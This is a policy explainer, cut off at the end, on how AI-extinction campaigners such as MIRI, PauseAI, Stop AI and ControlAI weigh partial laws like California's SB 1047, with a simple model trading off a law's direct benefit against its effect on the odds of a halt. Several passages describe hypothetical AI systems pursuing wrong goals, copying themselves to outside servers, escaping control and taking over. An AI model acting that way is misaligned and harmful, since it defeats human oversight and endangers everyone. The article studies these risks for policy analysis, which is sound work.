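# How activists who expect AI to cause human extinction treat partial AI laws such as SB 1047

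## The groups, what they demand and the measures they were offered

Since 2023 several small organisations have campaigned to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at every kind of mental work. Many of their leaders expect extinction by default: they think superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone unless governments stop its development. They therefore want a halt, a binding stop to the development of more powerful general AI, either permanently or until someone has shown how to do it safely. No country has enacted one. Legislators have instead proposed partial measures, which are laws, tests and pledges that constrain AI developers but leave them free to build more powerful systems. The best known is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive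 models to take precautions against catastrophe. Campaigners who expect extinction have had to decide whether to support measures that they believe would not prevent it.

### Why some people expect extinction

*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argues that AI will not level off at human ability. It cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human in three days, and adds that an AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement. MIRI thinks that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that such a system would be lethal.

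In a written statement to US senators, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why AI systems could end up with the wrong goals. Machine learning, he wrote, is closer to growing a system than to building one. Developers choose a learning procedure and feed it data, and they get trillions of numbers that somehow produce useful behaviour. Nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to do. The argument doesn't require malice. Bourgon wrote that humans have wiped out many species over the last 10,000 years without hating them, because human aims happened to conflict with theirs. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence will not allow a retry, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*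 (2025).

Critics dispute each of these steps. The conclusion also holds only "with present methods", a condition that matters for policy. Bourgon told the senators that the problem is probably solvable in principle, though perhaps only after several generations of research. On that view, a good policy gives researchers much more time.

### Five organisations

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, is by far the oldest of the groups and has perhaps the bleakest outlook. For most of its life it worked on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. It now writes, briefs officials and drafts policy. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025, and Soares now argues for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Bourgon's statement to Congress in November 2023, before SB 1047 existed, asked for a global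 coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The statement also recommended partial measures "in the meantime". Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new US AI Safety Institute, which might get the power to stop a dangerous project. Congress would clarify when developers are liable for harm.

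Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name was inspired by an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, had published two months earlier. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that FLI is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Maxime Fournes runs the international organisation and Meindertsma chairs its board. Its volunteers hold lawful protests, often timed to intergovernmental summits on AI. PauseAI's *About Us* lists one outside the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and a set across thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes (2026) put the group's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000 and its largest protest at 300 people. They say the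 goal is to prevent catastrophe and the pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", which leaves room for PauseAI to back other measures.

Holly Elmore founded and directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own approach. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild-animal welfare. London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?* quotes the demand on the group's website: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." The group demonstrates on Capitol Hill and meets members of Congress.

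Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI as a breakaway group in 2024. They wanted to break the law peacefully, which PauseAI forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI's protesters have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both founders in 2025, and by April 2026 it had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore.

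Stop AI wants a permanent ban rather than a pause, because it holds that no experiment could ever prove that a smarter-than-human AI will stay safe. Under its plan, governments would destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They would start with models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. Stop AI would then lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP for anything that uses neural networks. This would forbid nearly all neural networks, since an ordinary laptop can perform that many operations in seconds. (The group likens this cap to the power of IBM's Watson computer, and appears to have confused a total number of operations with a number per second.) It also wants a federal agency staffed only by people who believe that controlling smarter-than-human AI is impossible. It hopes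 to achieve its demands by drawing 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on campaigns against governments.

ControlAI works mostly in parliaments. Andrea Miotti founded and runs it. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup led by Connor Leahy, and organises no demonstrations. ControlAI's *About Us* lists draft bills for Britain and the United States alongside videos and advertising campaigns. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and that over 110 British lawmakers had joined a coalition that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security.

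ControlAI says superintelligence "would risk our extinction as a species", which is slightly milder than MIRI's wording, but its demand is no milder. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Yet ControlAI also advised on a 2026 amendment in the British Parliament that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. This is a partial measure because developers could keep building until an emergency came.

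These groups do not always get along. Stop AI has attacked Yudkowsky on social media, and one of its protesters shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has also warned about extinction.

### How certain they are

People in this field often state a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI leads to catastrophe. AI Impacts, which collects these figures, records that Yudkowsky in 2022 put the chance that human-level general AI kills "literally everyone" at about 100 per cent, and that Soares in 2021 put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 77 per cent. Soares gave The Times a figure of "at least 95%" in August 2025, but that estimate assumed current trends continue, so it isn't directly comparable with his earlier one. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) quotes the remark as "If we don't veer off our current path, there's almost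 no chance." Leahy told FLI's podcast in November 2024 that the risk was 90 per cent or more.

Meindertsma's figure looks much lower. PauseAI's undated *List of p(doom) values* implies about 40 per cent and notes that the remaining 60 per cent "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so the figure already allows for the chance of a pause. Suppose that 50 of those 60 points stand for a successful pause and 10 for luck or good engineering. Then in the half of cases where no pause happens, catastrophe follows in 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Much of the difference between Meindertsma and Soares may therefore come from hope about politics, with little disagreement about the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares express misgivings about assigning a single p(doom) in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on their book's website.

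Many members and allies are far from certain that AI will cause extinction. PauseAI ends its own list of estimates by inviting readers to join "however high your p(doom) is". Bengio gave a figure of 20 per cent in July 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10 per cent. His own impression, before allowing for other people's opinions, is above 50 per cent. At one summit of people who work on AI safety, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and nine respondents, or 15 per cent of them, said 70 per cent or more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers in general, the median was 5 per cent over a hundred years. A campaign for a halt can therefore include people who think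 a modest law would remove much of the danger and people who think it would remove almost none.

### What a halt would look like

PauseAI's proposal is a useful yardstick because it is specific. The version of 9 October 2024, ten days after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, calls for a treaty, signed by every member of the United Nations, that would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. PauseAI (2024) would let this agency veto the deployment of models, as well as new training runs above a certain size. It suggests a threshold of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is low enough to cover GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019.

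The stricter rule applies to general AI "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody could train unless its safety "can be guaranteed". A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers or regulators would expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

The third test matters because algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a stronger model each year. The rule would not cover narrow systems, such as software that finds cancers in scans. Inspectors would enforce it by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI says that if nobody can solve the safety problem, nobody should ever train the systems the rule covers.

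This puts the burden of proof on the developer before training starts. Under a partial measure, a company may usually go ahead if it has taken certain steps or given the government certain information. The leading companies passed 10^25 FLOP in training long ago, so if governments adopted the rule in late 2026, it would block every successor to the current frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) until someone could vouch for its safety.

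PauseAI's proposal is less absolute about how to achieve a halt. It says that individual countries "can and should" act now, and names California in particular, but concedes that no country will hold back for long if others do not. To slow development, it also recommends banning training on copyrighted material and making developers liable when people use their systems to commit crimes, though both measures fall well short of a halt.

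### Allies with other starting points

Much of the support for the same bills came from organisations whose case does not depend on extinction being the default outcome. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can sincerely sign that statement and support a law that lowers the risk to 4 per cent. The center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and FLI also backed the bill.

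But their leaders have given high estimates of the risk. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80 per cent in December 2023. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, calculated in 2025 that highly advanced AI was 90 per cent likely to threaten humanity, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. A leader's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to which camp an organisation belongs to. Its public demands are a better guide, though FLI is a borderline case even by that measure, since it called for a pause in 2023 and pays for much of PauseAI's work. Coalitions also make the camps harder to distinguish. FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), together with the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

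### The partial measures

These are the main laws, tests and pledges on which the campaigners had to take a position:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy, a company's own promise to match safeguards to its models' measured capabilities.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, and the British and American governments announce safety institutes to test frontier models.
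- **May 2024:** At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies promise to publish safety frameworks, their written plans for testing for and limiting severe risks.
- **August 2024:** The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with duties for general-purpose models from August 2025.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 after California's legislature has passed it.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower Californian law centred on transparency.
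- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which covers similar ground.

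## What SB 1047 would have required and what it left alone

People who read SB 1047 disagreed sharply about how strong it was, and the bill's text gives some support to both sides. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, wrote that it "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". Newsom (2024) complained in his veto message that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions".

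### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it, which in California means they worked with its author to pass it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, lists no votes against it in three Senate committees. The full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May.

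Opposition grew in the Assembly, the lower house. Committees there approved the bill by 8–0 in June, 9–1 in July and 11–3 on 15 August, when Wiener agreed to amendments that weakened it. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, although only one senator had voted against the earlier version.

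Other sources give different counts. Ghaffary (2024) reported the Assembly vote as 41–9. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener announced it as 49–15, and gave the final Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The counts probably differ because members can add or change votes after the first count. One member switching from yes to no would turn 49–15 into the official 48–16.

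Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but his main objections were that the bill was too narrow in one respect and too strict in another. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also made the same demands of a large model whether people used it for something risky or something trivial. He wanted rules that considered where a system was deployed and were based on evidence about how AI was developing. In a reply published by his office, Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The three sponsors, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), called the veto a setback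 for responsible AI development around the world.

Anyone who expects AI to cause extinction by default would consider Newsom's complaint about trivial uses irrelevant, because they think the danger comes from what a system can do, regardless of its current use. His worry about smaller models is a stronger objection.

### Which models and which harms it covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model counted if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. (PauseAI's proposed compute threshold is one-tenth as high and has no minimum cost.) The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on additional data), but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

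From 2027 a state agency could have changed the law's thresholds for the number of operations, but changing the dollar thresholds, beyond adjusting them for inflation, would have taken a new law. As computing got cheaper, the fixed dollar thresholds would have exempted steadily more powerful models, and better algorithms would have added to the effect. When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a new model reaches the two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, at the same point. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $50 million and fall outside the law, and a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 before the law applied.

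Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defined by type and scale:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a human;
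- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, or if the model didn't materially contribute to it.

### One training run, from plan to release

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in early 2026 a company plans to train a model on rented computers, using 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million.

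SB 1047 would have placed duties on the owner of the computers as well as on the company developing the model. These duties covered any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which could in theory reach the bill's compute threshold in about twelve days. The owner would have had to record who the customer was and how they paid, assess whether they intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut off the machines they were using. But the owner could still have accepted the customer, and would have had to show its records to California's attorney general only on request, so these duties would have done no more than delay the customer while the paperwork was completed.

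The company must do several things before it can lawfully begin training. It must protect the model against theft, including by well-resourced attackers. It must be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which means promptly stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It must also write a safety and security protocol, in effect a compulsory safety framework, that explains how it will test for critical harms, what safeguards it will use and when it would order a full shutdown. It must publish the protocol and send a copy to the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger the public, but the attorney general can demand the full version.

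A company with poor security or no safety protocol would have had to fix this before it started training, which might have taken months. But it would not have needed a licence or anyone's approval, and it would have decided for itself when it was ready to start.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to stop the run at this stage, for instance because the protocol is a sham. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". The attorney general would need enough information about the project to make the case, and at this point would have little besides the company's own documents.

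Once training is under way, the company must follow its protocol as written. If it has promised to stop training when the model tries to copy itself to outside servers, it must stop when that happens. The bill can therefore force a company to halt a training run, but only under conditions the company has chosen. Those conditions could be strict or almost nonexistent, depending on how cautious the company is. The company could also revise the protocol later, as long as it described the procedure for doing so in advance and published any material change within 30 days.

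The company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents would have included the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and autonomous behaviour that no user requested, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A report would not have stopped anything by itself, but it could have led the attorney general to go to court.

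The bill's strictest rule applies after training. The company has to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remains, the company may not release the model or use it for anything except training and evaluating it. On a plain reading, that also rules out internal uses such as having the model work on designing its successor, which is among the uses that most worry people who fear runaway self-improvement. The company could still keep and test the model, and it could start training a larger one if it repeated the preparatory steps.

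If the company decided that the remaining risk was reasonable, it could release the model without anyone's approval. It would then have 30 days to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or a more senior officer, assessing the critical harms the model might cause. The state might therefore not receive this assessment until the public had had the model for a month. Every year afterwards, the company would have to submit another statement, review its safeguards and hire an independent auditor. If any of this revealed a serious violation, the attorney general could ask a court to take the model out of use.

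SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to silence or punish employees who warned the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, at any stage, about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection would have applied even if the employer had broken no law or the model was too small for the bill's other rules. Officials would otherwise have depended largely on what the company chose to write down, so a worried engineer might have been their best chance of hearing about a dangerous run in time.

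The fines are modest compared with the sums involved. For a violation that causes death, injury, property damage or theft, or that creates an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum is 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with $200 million in computing costs, that means $20 million and then $60 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages. The safety duties do not apply where they strictly conflict with a federal contract.

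### What the August amendments removed

The version that reached Newsom was weaker than the one that the first Assembly committees had approved. These are the main reductions that Calvin listed on 15 August:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division receives companies' full protocols and audit reports | No new division; an existing agency updates the compute thresholds and issues guidance and audit rules |
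| False statements | Companies certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which is a crime | Companies submit "statements of compliance"; the bill creates no new criminal liability |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines on developers | Possible without harm or imminent risk | Only after harm, or when a violation creates an imminent risk |
| Court orders | The text names full shutdown and deletion as remedies | Ordinary injunctions; the text names neither |
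| Tests | Companies specify their tests before training | Companies record their tests before use or release |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent minimum cost | Companies that spend less than $10 million have no duties, and no agency can change this |

Removing the division was a large change. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that a state body to oversee developers had been part of the plan since at least the March version. A Board of Frontier Models survived and grew from five members to nine, one of them an AI safety expert, but its main job was to approve the agency's rules and guidance, and it had no authority over individual models.

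The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" probably matters more to a campaigner who wants a halt. The test was how confident anyone can be that the model is safe, and it became whether the developer acted as a sensible person would have in its place. A developer can pass the new test and still cause a catastrophe. Calvin defended the new wording on the grounds that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody could foresee every harm. Someone who expects extinction by default would take the same facts as a reason not to train the model at all.

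The limit on fines has a similar problem. Companies could have skipped some of their duties for years without being fined, so long as nothing went wrong and no danger was imminent. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction, but would have had to meet the strict standard that Calvin described.

Some of the August changes made the bill stronger. It now required companies to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the division. It also made the rules for auditors binding, set fines for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, and let officials publish whistleblowers' complaints.

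### How much of it dealt with loss of control

The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the bill. Its opening findings mention that AI might enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks "if not properly subject to human controls". Legislators had still seen warnings about extinction. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, begins by quoting current and former AI company employees who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

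Several provisions would still have applied to an AI that escaped human control. The bill's definition of critical harm included crimes by a model acting with little oversight. Companies would have had to report the escape of a model's weights and be able to shut the model down. They would also have had to explain how their tests addressed the risk that someone would use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. This was the closest the bill came to covering AI that improves itself.

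These provisions suit a system that humans can still overpower. The shutdown duty would have covered only copies that the developer controlled, so it would have done nothing about a copy that had escaped. Fines and damages would come too late if, as Soares believes, humanity gets no second try. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The comparison would not have settled the matter, but if the whole industry took the same reckless gamble, each company could have cited the others in its defense.

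The bill's effect would have depended largely on what judges considered an "unreasonable risk". A judge who thought extinction as likely as Soares does could hardly have let any company use a superintelligent model. But the prohibition covered use and release, and Soares fears that merely building such a system would be fatal. The bill did refer to a duty of reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and a bold attorney general might have tried to stop a training run on that basis. Because of the veto, no court decided how far this duty went.

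Soares is therefore right about the bill's routine requirements. It would have required an annual compliance statement, audit and review, and a company confident in its model would have met little except paperwork before release. But he is wrong about the bill's stronger powers, because his summary leaves out the ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown duty, the protection for whistleblowers and the possibility of an injunction. These would have mattered most when a company's own tests or staff had found something alarming.

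Soares also wrote that the first drafts had "the faintest of teeth" until the legislature removed them. Calvin described the August changes as Wiener's own amendments, made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener's description of the result was fairly close to Soares's. On the day the Assembly passed the bill, Wiener's office quoted him calling it a "light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised to do.

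## Why the same expectation of extinction can favour or oppose a partial law

A campaigner could accept Wiener's description of SB 1047 as a light-touch bill and still not know whether to support it. A small reduction in danger is better than none, but the bill might also have raised or lowered the chance that governments would later agree to a halt. For someone who expects extinction by default, a halt is almost the only way to survive. A simple model can illustrate how the two effects trade off, though its numbers are not the activists' own.

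### The model

Let h be the chance of a halt in time, and r the chance that, without one, companies go on to build AI that causes human extinction. If we assume for now that a halt means survival, the chance of extinction is (1 − h)r, and the chance of survival is 1 − (1 − h)r.

A partial law may make AI development somewhat safer, which lowers r by d. It may also change the politics, which moves the chance of a halt from h to h + δ, where δ can be positive or negative.

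The direct benefit only matters in futures without a halt, so it adds (1 − h)d to the chance of survival. The political effect moves a share δ of all futures from "no halt" to "halt". Each of those futures would have carried a risk of r − d, since the law had already lowered it, and now carries none. That adds δ(r − d). In total, the law changes the chance of survival by

(1 − h)d + δ(r − d).

People who agree about r and d can disagree about whether δ is positive or negative. Some think a first law makes a stronger one easier to pass. Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that a mild bill makes the danger harder to believe. Others fear that safety rules make further scaling look acceptable.

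### A pessimist and a moderate

Two hypothetical campaigners both put the chance of a halt at 10 per cent. The pessimist puts r at 0.95, the figure Soares gave for what happens if current trends continue, and the moderate puts it at 0.20, Bengio's figure from 2023. The pessimist expects the law to cut the risk by half a percentage point, and the moderate expects a cut of four points. Neither knows whether the law would raise or lower the chance of a halt by two points.

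| | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt (r) | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Direct cut in that risk (d) | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Chance of survival without the law | 14.5% | 82.0% |
| With the law, if δ = +0.02 | 16.8% | 85.9% |
| With the law, if δ = −0.02 | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| Break-even δ | about −0.005 | −0.225 |

For the pessimist, the direct benefit is 0.9 × 0.005, or 0.45 of a percentage point. The political effect is 0.02 × 0.945, or 1.89 points, about four times as large. The law therefore improves the chance of survival by about 2.3 points or worsens it by about 1.4, depending on the sign of δ. For the moderate, the direct benefit is 3.6 points and the political effect is only about 0.3, so the law is worth having either way because it improves the chance of survival by 3.9 or 3.3 points.

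The break-even δ is the change in the chance of a halt at which the law makes no difference to survival, −(1 − h)d/(r − d). The pessimist should oppose the law if it would lower the chance of a halt from 10 per cent to below about 9.5 per cent. The moderate's break-even is a fall of 22.5 percentage points, which is impossible from a starting chance of 10 per cent. Even if the law ruled out a halt, the moderate would still expect it to raise the chance of survival by two percentage points.

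Nobody can measure whether a state bill changed the chance of a worldwide halt by half a percentage point. Two pessimists who agree on what every clause of the bill does may therefore take opposite sides because they have different hunches about politics.

### Why near-certainty moves the argument

In the break-even formula, r matters only through its effect on the fraction of the risk that the law removes. That fraction is a fifth on the moderate's estimates and about a two-hundredth on the pessimist's. A pessimist who also believed that the law would remove a fifth of the risk would have the same break-even as the moderate, and would no longer need to worry about δ.

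But it would be strange for a pessimist to believe that a partial law would remove a fifth of the risk. Cutting a 95 per cent risk by a fifth leaves 76 per cent, which raises the chance of surviving without a halt from 5 per cent to 24. The pessimist would have to believe that a law like SB 1047, which let each company judge its own model, would make survival nearly five times as likely. People who are nearly certain of extinction usually expect a modest law to achieve little, because they tend to think that the problem is hard in several ways at once, though near-certainty doesn't logically require this.

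Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes his view that humanity is at the bad end of a "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom. Because the response to the problem is inadequate in many respects, improving only one of them does little good. The effect can be shown using odds, the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. An improvement that raises the chance of survival from 80 to 84 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Multiplying the odds by the same amount raises a 5 per cent chance of survival to only about 6.5 per cent. Using this larger 1.5-point reduction in extinction risk in the pessimist's calculation gives a change of +3.2 or −0.6 points, so whether the change is positive or negative still depends on the sign of δ.

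Yudkowsky has also urged people to maximise the logarithm of the odds of survival, according to Jeffrey Ladish's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. This gives people a reason to keep working even when the chance of survival is tiny, but it doesn't change whether they should favour or oppose a partial law, because the log odds rise whenever the probability of survival does.

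Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged the bill mainly by its direct effects. In *Thoughts on SB 1047*, from May 2024, he went through the bill's tests, exemptions and definitions and concluded that helping it pass was worthwhile, though even good enforcement would not be "sufficient to ensure safety". He listed the beliefs his support depended on, including that AI poses a substantial risk of catastrophe and that courts would not punish developers who had tested their models reasonably well. None of these beliefs concerned whether the bill would make a halt more or less likely.

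In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 75 per cent with almost no effort and 7 per cent with the most ambitious of five levels of effort. Someone with those estimates can be very gloomy about the current path and still think safety measures could remove most of the danger. On this view, a law that moved the world part of the way from the higher risk to the lower could have a large direct effect, though no bill like SB 1047 would move it all the way.

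Conversely, a person with a moderate r who thinks a bill does almost nothing should care mostly about δ. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of the first draft, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, said that the effects on later laws "mostly dominate what I think of this particular bill", since the bill itself would help only a little, if at all.

MIRI's change of strategy pushed it further in this direction. In April 2024 MIRI (2024) wrote in its newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time. In the model, both r and h rose. A higher h reduces a law's expected direct benefit, because the law is less likely to be needed. If the pessimist put the chance of a halt at 50 per cent, a fall in that chance of only about a quarter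 of a percentage point would cancel the law's benefit.

### What the model leaves out

**The effect of delay.** The model allows only a halt or no halt, but a law might slow every leading company by six months. In the basic model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. If that fraction is a tenth, six months of delay cuts a 95 per cent risk by nearly five points, ten times the direct benefit that the pessimist assumed. If it is a hundredth, the cut is about half a point. Under Bostrom's assumption, each year of research removes the most points for people who start with the highest risk, whereas on Yudkowsky's S-curve it removes the fewest for them, because they are at the flat end.

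The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. That would favour a rule like SB 1047's ban on using a finished model that poses an unreasonable risk. Soares thinks that building such a system could itself be fatal, so he would want the delay earlier. Extra time might also help campaigners win over governments, and this benefit would count towards δ.

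The chance of a halt, h, depends both on whether governments will want one in time and on whether they could then enforce it. If there is a 20 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of the second, h is 10 per cent. A law that makes governments better at tracking chips and closing data centres might raise the 50 per cent to 60, and h to 12 per cent. But if the same law also reassured politicians so much that the chance of their wanting a halt fell to 15 per cent, h would fall to 9 per cent, and the pessimist should oppose the law.

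This distinction helps to explain MIRI's position. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI said that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier development would prevent disaster, and feared that most legislation would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". But it also asked governments and AI companies for an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, sufficient to stop dangerous development if they decided to. An off-switch is only a partial measure until someone uses it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still recommends building one first and then probably using it for a long halt.

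A few parts of SB 1047 might have served this purpose, such as the requirement that owners of large computing clusters know their customers and be able to cut them off. A commenter on *What is SB 1047 for?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, valued the shutdown plans because they would get governments to ask when a full shutdown was necessary and how to verify it. The bill's shutdown duty was much narrower than MIRI's off-switch, since each developer had to be able to stop only its own models.

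The pessimist in the example is sure that r is 0.95, but real people are usually less sure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* notes that published figures differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom.

Doubt tends to favour a partial law, so how sure campaigners are of their estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. A campaigner might think that the pessimist is probably right but the moderate could be, and expect the law to lower the chance of a halt by two points in either case. The law would then reduce the chance of survival by 1.4 points if the pessimist is right and increase it by 3.3 points if the moderate is. The campaigner should support the law once the moderate has a little over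 a 30 per cent chance of being right. At that point, their average estimate of r would be about 72 per cent, which is still a high p(doom).

The assumption that a halt means survival requires the halt to hold everywhere and whatever people build afterwards to be safe. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*) would keep the ban until development can proceed without the risks of extinction, war and misuse that the treaty is meant to prevent. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move underground or to less cooperative countries, or a military exemption might put it in the hands of people who care less about safety. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.

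If a halt itself carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction, the pessimist's position would barely change, because a halt would still cut the risk from about 95 per cent to 10. The moderate would gain only six percentage points from each future moved to a halt, instead of the sixteen in the simple model. If a halt carried more than a 16 per cent risk, the moderate would prefer the law and no halt.

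Bostrom also counts the people who will die of disease and old age while they wait. In his simplest comparison, people alive today live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with safe superintelligence. A 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, which is more than 40, so by this measure launching superintelligence immediately is better than never launching it, even at Soares's own estimate of the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. It is also an argument against a permanent ban, which Stop AI wants and MIRI does not. Waiting is better in Bostrom's basic model, where safety improves with time. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about fifteen years when the risk starts at 95 per cent and about eight months when it starts at 20 per cent.

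## Backing a partial law as a first step

Holly Elmore wants governments to stop companies from building more powerful AI. In August 2024 she asked Californians to help pass SB 1047, even though the bill would have let them continue. Campaigners who want a halt can defend supporting a partial law with the stepping-stone argument that a partial measure makes a later halt more likely (a positive δ in the model).

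### The August 2024 calls

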